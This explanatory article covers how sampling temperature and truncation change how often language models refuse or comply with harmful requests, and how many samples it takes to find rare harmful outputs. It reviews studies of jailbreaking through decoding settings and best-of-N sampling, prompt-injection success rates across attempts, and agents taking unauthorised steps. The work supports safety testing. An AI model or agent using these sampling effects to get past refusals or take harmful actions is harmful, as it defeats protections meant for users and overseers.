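# Sampling temperature, entropy collapse and the determinism of harmful model outputs

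## How a language model samples an answer

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text one small piece at a time. At each step the model computes a probability for every piece that could come next, and a much simpler program, the decoder, picks one. The decoder usually picks at random, in proportion to the probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. A setting called sampling temperature controls how often the decoder picks a piece other than the most likely one.

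Most of the resulting variation is harmless rewording, but some of it isn't. A model can refuse a dangerous request ninety-nine times and comply on the hundredth, and a tester who has seen one refusal can't tell that model from one that always refuses. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues from such facts that developers should stop treating determinism as the default goal. That conclusion is open to dispute, but the paper starts from the correct premise that a language model defines a probability distribution over answers, P(y | x), where x is the input and y the answer, rather than storing one answer per question.

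### From scores to tokens

The pieces are tokens: words, parts of words, punctuation marks, spaces. A model has a fixed vocabulary of them, typically tens or hundreds of thousands. Everything the model receives before it answers is the context, which includes the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far and the results of any tools. From the context the model computes one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Logits can be negative and needn't add up to anything in particular, so a formula known as the softmax turns them into probabilities:

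p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, T is the temperature, and the denominator sums over the whole vocabulary so that the probabilities add up to one. Temperature's only effect is to divide every logit by T. The ratio between the probabilities of tokens i and j is exp((z_i − z_j) / T), so a small T magnifies any gap between their logits and a large T shrinks it.

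*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes a toy case in which a customer-service agent receives a refund request and has four possible next tokens, each standing for an action.

| Next action | Logit | Probability at T = 0.5 | At T = 1 | At T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
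| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) explains that temperature changes how far the top token leads the others but does not change their ranking. As T falls towards zero, the probability gathers on the top token, and as T grows without limit, the distribution approaches an even split. Between those extremes every token keeps some probability, however small.

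To choose a token, the decoder draws a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, a draw below 0.637 selects the look-up, a draw from there to 0.839 selects escalation, and higher draws select the remaining options. The decoder then adds the chosen token to the context, and the model computes new logits. A starting value called the seed determines every draw, so two runs with the same seed, the same context and identical arithmetic produce the same text.

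Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token instead of drawing one at random. Most software uses it when the temperature is set to zero, because the sampling formula would divide by zero at T = 0. Outputs from commercial services still vary somewhat at this setting because of how the services run many requests together.

Truncation sampling lies between greedy decoding and sampling from the full vocabulary. The decoder discards the unlikely tokens, rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one, and samples from the tokens that are left. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) introduced min-p, which keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's.

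One of these rules can exclude an action that another keeps. For the refund agent at temperature 2, top-p with p = 0.9 keeps only three actions, which together hold 0.922 of the probability, so the probability of "deny the request" drops to exactly zero. Min-p with a fraction of 0.1 sets the threshold at 0.045 and keeps denial, with a probability of 0.079.

When one word is much more likely than the rest, min-p can remove more candidates than top-p. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a sentence about rainbows whose obvious next word is "light". The probability of "light" is 98.3% at temperature 1 but falls to 34.4% at temperature 3. Top-p raises it only to 38.2%, because a long tail of poor candidates still fits under the cumulative limit. Min-p keeps only "light" and "sunlight", which raises "light" to 80.9%.

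### From tokens to whole answers

Users see whole answers, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given everything before it. *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models* (2026) sets this out as the chain rule of probability:

P(y | x) = P(y_1 | x) × P(y_2 | x, y_1) × … × P(y_n | x, y_1, …, y_{n−1})

The probability of an answer shrinks quickly as the answer gets longer. An answer of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of about 7 in 10 billion. The number of possible answers also grows quickly. With a vocabulary of 50,000, Hydari and Iqbal count about 10^94 possible sequences of only 20 tokens. The combined probability of all answers of some kind, such as all refusals, is therefore more useful than the probability of one particular long answer.

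The decoder applies temperature to one token at a time, without looking ahead, which isn't the same as sharpening or flattening the distribution over whole answers. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and that A leads to ten equally likely endings while B leads to only one. The most likely whole answer starts with B and has a probability of 0.4, since each answer starting with A has a probability of only 0.06. Greedy decoding still picks A because it is the more likely first token. Shih and colleagues (2023), in *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling*, call the usual practice "myopic" for this reason. They propose a way to approximate temperature scaling over whole sequences, because the exact calculation would require an infeasible sum over every possible sequence.

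Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. The formula H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i gives it in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads 99% of the time has 0.08 bits, and an outcome that is certain has 0 bits. The refund agent's distribution has an entropy of 0.69 bits at temperature 0.5, 1.39 at temperature 1 and 1.78 at temperature 2. The maximum for four options is 2 bits.

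Those figures describe one token choice. The entropy of whole answers is the entropy of the first token, plus the average entropy of the second given the first, and so on to the end. If 200 tokens average 0.1 bits each, the total is 20 bits, the same entropy as an even choice among about a million answers. A model can therefore look nearly deterministic at every step and still rarely repeat an answer word for word.

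For a single choice, a higher temperature always means higher entropy, unless all the options are tied. Mattei and Loureiro found that this can fail for whole answers. Their counterexample is a model that produces two tokens, each either 0 or 1. At temperature 1, the first token has a 51% chance of being 1. If it is 1, the second token is another 51–49 choice, but if it is 0, the second is 99% certain. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.5 slightly lowers the entropy of the two-token answer, from about 1.55 bits to 1.52. This happens because the chance that the first token is 1 falls from about 60% to 52%, so more answers start with 0, after which the second token is almost certain. The effect is tiny, and whether it matters in real models is an open question, but it is a reason to be careful with the common description of temperature as a dial for diversity.

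### What training does to the distribution

Training creates the distribution that decoding settings then reshape. Developers train models in stages, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents each stage for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The models' data, code and intermediate versions are all public.

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, up to 5.9 trillion tokens for Olmo 3. Two much shorter stages then strengthen skills such as mathematics and coding and extend the length of text the model can handle. The resulting base model has learned a great deal but doesn't reliably do what someone asks. If it receives a question, it may well continue with more questions.

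Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, trains the base model on example requests paired with good responses, so that it learns the form of an answer.

Preference training then raises the probability of answers that human or model judges rate above the alternatives. According to *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026), OpenAI's InstructGPT established the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers train a second model to predict the judges' ratings, then train the language model to produce answers that the second model rates highly. Olmo 3 uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes less compute and learns directly from pairs of better and worse answers, without a second model.

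The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts problems with checkable answers, a program marks the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more probable. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that Mellum 2, another recent model, used RLVR instead of RLHF because every training prompt allowed an unambiguous automatic check. Training therefore didn't need a separate reward model, whose noise could have overwhelmed the training signal.

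Real products depart from this order. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, reports that developers of reasoning and agent models often skip preference training. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train separate specialists in mathematics, coding, agent work and other domains, and then trained a single model to imitate them all. Blaming "RLHF" for a commercial model's tendency is therefore risky without knowing which stages that model went through.

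The stages after the base model took only about nine of the roughly 56 days needed to train and evaluate the largest Olmo 3 reasoning model. But they change the logits, and if training reverses the ranking of two tokens, adjusting the temperature can't restore the original order.

### The harm rate of a context

Take a context x, sample one answer, and check whether the answer is harmful. The probability that it is will be written p(x), the harm rate of the context:

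p(x) = Σ_y P(y | x) × h(x, y)

The sum runs over all possible answers, and h is 1 if the answer meets a stated criterion of harm and 0 otherwise. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this sum the elicitation probability of a query, and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) calls it query-risk.

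A harm rate can't be interpreted without knowing what counted as harmful. Angell and colleagues had a judge model score each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25 and counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful; a lower threshold could only have raised their figures. The rate also applies only to one set of decoding settings and one exact wording. When they rephrased requests, with no intent to trick the model, the harm rate could change by several orders of magnitude.

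"Harmful" covers actions as well as text. In a chat, the harmful answer is typically one that complies with a dangerous request. An agent is a model whose output another program reads as instructions, such as to search a database, edit a file or send a payment. Its harmful answer is an unauthorised or destructive step. Sampling works the same way in both cases, and Jones and colleagues apply one definition both to instructions for making dangerous substances and to power-seeking actions. But a single token can have further-reaching effects in an agent. Two runs may be identical until one draw produces "escalate" instead of "look up", and every later step then depends on a different context. A long task also gives many chances to fail. If each of 50 steps has an independent 0.1% chance of harm, about one run in twenty will include a harmful step.

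A harmful answer is almost always possible in the strict sense, because the softmax never assigns a token a probability of exactly zero. Only truncation or greedy decoding can rule an answer out completely. How often the answer appears in a given context is a separate question, and p(x) measures this. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. With greedy decoding, the model gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 samples per request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. Both figures are shares of requests, not the rate at which sampled answers are harmful. A request that yields one harmful answer in 10,000 counts towards the 74.0% just as much as one that yields thousands.

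The average harm rate doesn't show whether many copies of a model, meaning running instances with the same weights, give the harmful answer together. Suppose 1,000 copies all face the same context and draw independently, and the harm rate averaged over contexts is 1%. If every context has a harm rate of 1%, about ten copies fail each time. If instead one context in a hundred has a harm rate of 100% and the rest have none, all 1,000 copies fail in that context and none fail in the other ninety-nine.

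## How decoding settings change the chance of a harmful answer

Lowering the temperature makes a model's most likely choice more likely still. Whether that helps depends on what the choice is. The simplest case to calculate is one in which the whole answer turns on a single choice between refusing and complying. If refusal's logit is ahead by d, the softmax reduces to:

P(comply) = 1 / (1 + exp(d / T))

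A negative d means that compliance is ahead. Here are two contexts, one of each kind.

| Temperature | Harm rate, refusal ahead by 3 | Harm rate, compliance ahead by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.2% | 62.2% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 73.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.25% | 88.1% |
| 0 (greedy) | 0% | 100% |

Lowering the temperature moves the chance of a harmful answer in each context towards 0% or 100%, and raising it moves both chances towards 50%. Going from temperature 1 to 0.5 divides the harm rate in the first context by 19 but raises the rate in the second by only a fifth.

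The average harm rate over many contexts therefore depends on the mix. If half the contexts are of each kind, the average is 40% at temperature 2, 39% at 1, 44% at 0.5 and 50% at 0, so lowering the temperature changes the rate little at first and then raises it. If nine contexts in ten favour refusal, which is closer to a model with safety training, the averages are 23%, 12%, 9% and 10%. Even then, the rate is slightly lower at 0.5 than at 0.

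Real models have shown a similar pattern. Huang and colleagues (2023) found that changing decoding settings alone could undo refusals in the open models of the time. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on two Llama 2 chat models, drawing 49 answers to each of 100 harmful requests under each of 49 combinations of settings. The share of individual answers that complied stayed around 20% except at the highest temperatures. The share of requests with at least one compliant answer among the 49 rose with temperature and with looser top-k and top-p limits.

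Both results can hold because raising the temperature lowered the harm rate for many requests but raised it from effectively zero to slightly above zero for others. Such a small increase hardly changes the average, but it makes a harmful answer much more likely to appear when someone samples many times. The original experiment counted a request as a success if any of 392 answers complied, so a request with a harm rate of only 1% would succeed 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that the high success rates came from combining high-entropy settings with many attempts, and that the settings had much less effect on any one answer.

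### What truncation removes

Truncation can reduce a harm rate to exactly zero at ordinary temperatures. In the context where refusal is ahead by 3, refusal has a probability of 95.3% at temperature 1. If the decoder applies temperature before truncating, top-p with p = 0.9 keeps only refusal, and the harm rate falls from 4.7% to zero. Min-p with a fraction of 0.1 has the same effect, since 4.7% is less than a tenth of 95.3%.

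This protection ends abruptly. At temperature 1.36, refusal has just over 90% of the probability, and top-p discards compliance. At 1.37, refusal has just under 90%, so top-p keeps compliance and the harm rate jumps from zero to 10%. A tester who saw no harmful answers in a million samples at temperature 1 would have no warning of this jump.

Truncation can also remove the refusal. In the context where compliance is ahead by 1, compliance has a probability of 88.1% at temperature 0.5. Top-p sampling with p = 0.8 then discards the refusal, so the model complies every time. Like lowering the temperature, truncation pushes the probability of compliance in a given context towards 0% or 100%.

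A harmful answer can also be rare without containing any rare token, in which case truncation does not make it less likely. Suppose that an answer becomes harmful only if the model takes the less likely of two options at five successive points, each time with a probability of 30%. The harm rate is 0.3^5, or about 0.24%. Top-p at 0.9 and min-p at 0.1 both keep a 30% option, so the harm rate is the same as without truncation. Top-k is weaker still, because a limit of 20 keeps every token in the top 20, however improbable.

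The usual truncation settings still allow many such answers. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models, all with truncation on. Six used their default or recommended settings, such as top-p 0.95 with top-k 64 for Google's Gemma 4 models. The researchers drew ten samples at temperature 1 for each prompt that a model had refused under greedy decoding. Between 3% and 17% of those prompts, depending on the model, produced at least one coherent answer that wasn't a refusal. Some of the prompts were harmless and had been refused needlessly, so these figures are an upper limit on the share of refused prompts that led to a harmful answer.

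### Where the two-option case breaks down

A real model can refuse in many ways, and temperature acts on the probability of each token, not on the total probability of refusing. Suppose a model has three opening tokens that lead to refusal, each with a probability of 20%, and one that leads to compliance, with a probability of 40%. The model complies 40% of the time at temperature 1, 57% at temperature 0.5, and only 32% at temperature 2. With greedy decoding it always complies, because the compliant token is the most likely one. Greedy decoding still makes the harm rate in any context either 0% or 100%, but a harm rate measured at temperature 1 isn't enough to predict which.

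The two-option case works best if the first few tokens determine whether the model refuses, and there is decent evidence that they often do. For each of seven models, Howard and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal state at the end of the prompt, and it predicted almost perfectly whether greedy decoding would produce a refusal. They then sampled one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, at temperature 2. On prompts it refused under greedy decoding, 43% of samples departed from the greedy opening within four tokens. About half of those no longer matched any known refusal opening, and the rest were refusals worded differently.

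The formula also fails at very high temperatures. Because it assumes only two options, its harm rate approaches 50% as temperature rises, whereas a model sampling from tens of thousands of tokens produces noise. When Howard and colleagues first ran Llama-3.1-8B with its default truncation, top-p 0.9, their detector flagged 70.5% of its outputs as degenerate text at temperature 1.5 and 99.97% at temperature 2. They could test the model only after replacing top-p with a method that adapts its cut-off to the distribution.

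How a study scores incoherent text can decide its result. If gibberish counts as harmless, a high enough temperature makes any model look safe. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, instead counts every answer that isn't both safe and coherent as a failure. Under that rule, a model that never gave a harmful answer would still fail more often as the temperature rose. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) also sorts answers into "safe and coherent" and several kinds of failure. It reports that failures rose steadily with temperature and that no temperature removed them entirely. The second finding is more useful, because incoherence is unlikely to explain failures at low temperatures. Howard and colleagues put degenerate answers in a separate category, which seems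 the best solution.

### Larsen's study of refusal flips

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026), first released in December 2025 and since revised, reports the most detailed test of how temperature affects refusals. Larsen gave 876 harmful requests from two public test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 answers. The requests contained no text designed to get around refusals, and truncation was off.

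A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help with warnings, or compliance. Larsen counted a flip whenever the five answers to a request at one temperature didn't all get the same label.

| Temperature | Flips, Gemma 3 12B | Flips, Llama 3.1 8B | Flips, Qwen 2.5 7B | Flips, Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
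| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

The average rises from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1, but much of the rise occurs below 0.3, and Qwen 3 hardly changes above that. Across all 20 answers, between 18% and 28% of requests flipped at least once, depending on the model. The flips at temperature 0 come from numerical noise in the serving software and inconsistency in the judge. For Qwen 2.5, at least 9 of the 81 flips at temperature 0 occurred because the judge gave different labels to identical text.

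Temperature has a statistically clear but small effect. Larsen's stability index, the share of a request's answers that carry its most common label, fell on average from 0.977 at temperature 0 to 0.942 at temperature 1. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently temperatures rank in the same order across requests, was 0.038. Most requests got the same label every time at every temperature. This is expected from the two-option case, where a 10-logit lead for refusal gives a harm rate of about 1 in 22,000 at temperature 1, so five samples are very unlikely to include a harmful answer.

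The labels are not very reliable. A second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, labelled the answers of two of the models and agreed with the first judge on 89.1% of them. Most answers were obvious refusals, which raised the agreement rate. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement. When Larsen kept only the answers both judges agreed on, the flip rate for those two models, over all temperatures, fell from 26.8% to 17.5%.

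Many flips also had little to do with harm, because they were changes between refusing and helping partially. The average flip rate over all 20 answers was 24.9% with three labels (refusal, partial help and compliance). It drops to 17.8% if partial help counts as compliance, and to 11.4% if it counts as refusal. The 11.4% figure is the relevant one for how often a model moves between withholding and plainly giving harmful help.

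Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable. Larsen found 112 of them by keyword, and 89.3% fell below an index of 0.8, meaning fewer than 16 of 20 answers shared a label. The models complied with 45.9% of these requests. Only 22% of hacking requests were that unstable, and none of the 15 self-harm requests were. The overall flip rate gives the same weight to a model that sometimes quotes a song as to one that sometimes explains a poison, though the second is much more worrying.

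The rate of full compliance didn't rise with temperature. It was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests that answers sampled at higher temperatures may have been less coherent and so less able to help with the request. This is possible, especially with truncation off. But the rate could also fall if the answers stayed coherent. In contexts where compliance is the most likely response, raising the temperature makes it less likely, and if most of the compliant answers come from those contexts, the average rate falls too. Larsen's results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

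Larsen's advice on how many samples a tester needs is based only on Llama 3.1 8B. With greedy decoding, one answer matched the majority label of five answers 98.7% of the time. At temperature 1, one answer matched 90.3% of the time and three matched 94.8%. Larsen recommends one sample with greedy decoding, three at low temperatures, more at higher ones, and ten if the tester pools several temperatures.

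This advice is sound for finding out what a model usually does, but poor for finding out whether it ever does something harmful. If a model answers a request harmfully 5% of the time, the majority label will almost always be "refuse", and three samples will miss the harmful answer 86% of the time. The "true" label is also a weak reference point, since at a fixed temperature it is only the majority of five answers.

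### Larger models

Larsen tested no models above 12 billion parameters. Howard and colleagues tested models of up to 27 billion, including some from 2026. About half of their 2,650 prompts were requests that a model should refuse, and the rest were requests that it should answer. The table gives the share of prompts refused under greedy decoding that produced at least one coherent non-refusal in ten samples.

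| Model | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 10.5% | 15.8% | 20.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.2% | 21.7% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 10.9% | 14.9% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% |

Every model did worse as the temperature rose. The largest model did worse than the 9-billion-parameter Qwen at every temperature, so size doesn't predict how much a model worsens. But comparisons between models are weak because the truncation settings differed between families and even within the Qwen family. Llama's low figures may be partly due to the adaptive method it needed.

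The risk from a single sample is much lower. When a model refused under greedy decoding, a single sample at temperature 2, which is higher than most people ever use, was still a coherent refusal 91.9% of the time on average. When the greedy answer was harmless but not a refusal, only 0.7% to 1.4% of samples at temperature 2 were harmful. Raising the temperature mostly weakens refusals that were already borderline, and rarely turns an ordinary answer into a dangerous one.

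Comparable results for the leading commercial models are scarce, partly because outsiders can't always change the temperature. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026), a study of simulated survey answers, found that Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra reject any request to change the temperature from its default. *RefusalBench* (2026) measured how frontier models handle biology research prompts, but only at a temperature of 0.7 and with five trials per prompt, which the paper notes are too few to characterise rare behaviour. Applying the percentages from small open models to these systems would be a guess, although the softmax arithmetic is the same for all of them.

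### Agents

Small risks add up over an agent's many steps, so temperature may matter more for agents than for chat. Suppose that at each of 50 independent steps the safe action is 7 logits ahead of a harmful one. The share of runs that include a harmful step is then 4.5% at temperature 1, 77% at temperature 2 and 0.004% at temperature 0.5. But if the harmful action has the highest logit at even one of the 50 steps, a greedy agent (temperature 0) takes it on every run that reaches that step.

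Measurements from 2026 mostly cover whether agents succeed rather than whether they do harm, and they don't consistently show that a higher temperature helps or hurts. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran coding agents 60,000 times. One model, DeepSWE-preview, solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0 with a simple set of tools, but the effect varied widely between models. *ToolFailBench* (2026), a test of how agents use tools, found almost no effect on the 32-billion-parameter model QwQ, which scored 75.5% at temperature 0 and 75.6% with sampling. Sampling reduced the number of runs in which the model got stuck repeating itself from 34 to 22 in 1,000.

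*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise by government AI safety bodies from several countries. On its cybersecurity tasks, temperature also affected different models' results differently. More variation between attempts sometimes led to a solution that the most likely approach missed, and sometimes led the model away from an approach that would have worked.

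A harmful action that takes skill, such as breaking into a computer, depends on both of these effects. Raising the temperature may make an agent more likely to start and less likely to finish, or the reverse, and success rates on harmless tasks can't show which. No experiment has yet given agents the chance to do something unauthorised while varying only the temperature. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) came close to this design. It used simulated tools that always returned the same output for the same input, so any variation had to come from the model. But it ran every agent at temperature 1, and it lists the lack of a comparison across temperatures among its limitations.

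## How many samples it takes to find a rare harmful answer

Suppose that a model's harm rate in some context is 1 in 10,000. A tester who draws a handful of answers will almost certainly see only safe ones. If one answer is harmful with probability p, it is harmless with probability 1 − p. When the draws are independent, n answers are all harmless with probability (1 − p)^n, so:

P(at least one harmful answer in n samples) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

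If the probability p of a harmful answer is 1 in 10,000 per sample, the chance of seeing at least one is 1% with 100 samples and 63% with 10,000. Batches of 10,000 contain one harmful answer on average, but some contain more than one and 37% contain none. A 95% chance takes about 30,000 samples.

Researchers who measure capabilities use the same formula to calculate the chance that at least one of k attempts solves a problem, which they call pass@k. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked the formula against data on 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests. For each problem or request, the chance that every attempt failed shrank exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts.

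### What a clean test rules out

Testers usually have to work backwards, from a number of samples to a harm rate they don't know. Suppose n samples from one context contain no harmful answer. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n, known to statisticians as the rule of three. If 100 samples contain no harmful answer, the harm rate could still be as high as 3%. Ruling out a rate above one in a million takes three million such samples. For very small n, the exact equation is more accurate. Larsen's refusal flips came from five answers at each temperature, and a model with a harm rate of 45% could still refuse five times in a row.

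The bound applies only to what the tester sampled. If a thousand samples from one context are all harmless, that context's harm rate is at most 0.3%. If the tester instead takes one sample from each of a thousand contexts and all are harmless, the 0.3% limit applies to the average across contexts, so three contexts in a thousand could still give a harmful answer every time.

Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, is a current example. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, the upper bound on the average success rate is 2.3%. That is a good result, but even at a rate below this bound, an agent that reads thousands of hostile pages could still fail many times.

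### Averaging over contexts

Harm rates differ between contexts, so the average rate is a poor guide to how many contexts will produce a harmful answer after many samples. In each row of this table, the average harm rate is 1%. The columns give the share of contexts that have produced at least one harmful answer.

| Harm rates | 1 sample | 10 samples | 100 samples | 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
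| 1% in every context | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 10% in a tenth of contexts, zero elsewhere | 1% | 6.5% | 10% | 10% |
| 100% in a hundredth of contexts, zero elsewhere | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Beta distribution, α = 0.1 and β = 9.9 | 1% | 7.0% | 22% | 37% |

A test that samples each context once can't distinguish these four models. Variation between contexts always slows the rise, because contexts with high harm rates fail early and further samples from them add nothing to the count.

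The last row uses a Beta distribution, a standard family for quantities between 0 and 1. Its density is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1), and a small α gives most contexts a harm rate very close to zero. The simplest case is α = β = 1, where every harm rate from 0 to 1 is equally common. The share of contexts with no failure after n samples is then the average of (1 − p)^n over all p, which is 1/(n + 1). A tenth of contexts have had no failure after 9 samples, and a hundredth after 99. This share follows a power law, which declines much more slowly than the exponential (1 − p)^n for a single context.

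The power law appears because the contexts that survive n samples are mostly those with a harm rate below about 1/n. As n grows, that threshold falls, and the number of survivors depends on how many contexts lie beneath it. For a Beta distribution, their share is proportional to n^(−α). Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, give the exact formula and its limit for large n:

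Share with no failure = Γ(α+β) Γ(β+n) / [Γ(β) Γ(α+β+n)] ≈ [Γ(α+β) / Γ(β)] × n^(−α)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that aren't whole. In the last row of the table, where α is 0.1, taking ten times as many samples multiplies the share of clean contexts by about 0.8, and half the contexts are still clean after 10,000 samples.

The distribution needn't be a Beta. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b if and only if the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1). This also explains why Llama 3 8B Instruct was an exception. It gave a harmful answer to every request within the sampling budget, so it had no group of nearly safe contexts to slow the curve, and the overall attack success rate rose faster than a power law.

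Feng and colleagues find, as earlier studies did, that someone who keeps sampling until one answer is harmful (best-of-N sampling) keeps becoming more likely to succeed as the number of attempts grows. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues that this increase does not follow a true power law, because the exponent drifts as attempts accumulate and harm rates across prompts look log-normal rather than Beta-distributed. If the exponent rises with the number of attempts, as Biroli's model predicts, long-range forecasts that use a fixed exponent will underestimate how many contexts eventually fail.

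### Why a few contexts dominate early failures

Suppose 10 of 1,000 contexts have a harm rate of 10% and the other 990 have a harm rate of 1 in 10,000. A tester who samples each context once will get, on average, one harmful answer from the first 10 and about 0.1 from the other 990, so 1% of the contexts produce about 91% of the harmful answers.

After 10,000 samples per context, all 10 fragile contexts have failed, but so have about 626 of the others. If the developer had fixed the fragile contexts, the average harm rate would have fallen by a factor of 11, from 0.11% to 0.01%, but the share of contexts with at least one failure after 10,000 samples would still have been roughly 63%. Fixing the failures that appear first is well worth doing for ordinary users, who ask once, but it does little against someone who can ask 10,000 times.

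### Attempt counts in system cards

Some of Anthropic's system cards, the testing reports published with its models, now give the success rate of prompt injection after several attempts, which shows this mixture of rates in commercial models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100, from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. If every case had shared the 4.7% rate, the figures would have been 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100, so some cases must have been much harder than others.

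The setting can matter more than the number of attempts. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports that all 200 attack attempts on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on and no added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate reached 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

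Newer models do much better. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives these results on another Gray Swan benchmark:

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

After one attempt, the rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8, so 15 attempts raised both about tenfold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it covers. These figures aren't comparable with those for Opus 4.5 because the benchmarks differ. An attempt may also be a new attack rather than a new sample from the same context, so the success rate may reflect variation in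 the attacks as well as in the model's sampling.

Few developers report anything like this. VentureBeat compared documents available in mid-2026 and found that Anthropic reported results at 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark in its card for Opus 4.8. OpenAI reported a single score in its card for GPT-5.5, and Google published no prompt injection results for Gemini 3 models. A buyer can't tell from a single score which row of the earlier table a model resembles.

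### Forecasting failures that no one has seen

A developer can't run billions of test queries before a release, so several researchers have tried to predict rare failures from small samples. The simplest case is more samples from the same contexts. Feng and colleagues estimate α from n samples per context, then extend the curve to a larger number N:

Share failed after N = 1 − (1 − share failed after n) × (n/N)^α

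If 40% of contexts have failed after 100 samples and α is 0.3, the forecast for 1,000 samples is 70%. In tests, forecasts for 1,000 samples based on the first 100 were off by an average of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler baseline. But α depends on the requests, the model and the judge, so a developer who changes any of them has to estimate it again.

Jones and colleagues address the harder problem of contexts that no one has tested. They estimate a harm rate for each test query and extrapolate from the ten highest to the rates expected in a larger set of queries. Their method assumes that, among the riskiest queries, −log p, where p is the harm rate, shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a harm rate of 10^−6 and the riskiest in 1,000 has a rate of 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from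 6 to 4, so the forecast is 10^−2.7, or about 1 in 460, for the riskiest query in 10,000 and about 1 in 60 for the riskiest in 100,000.

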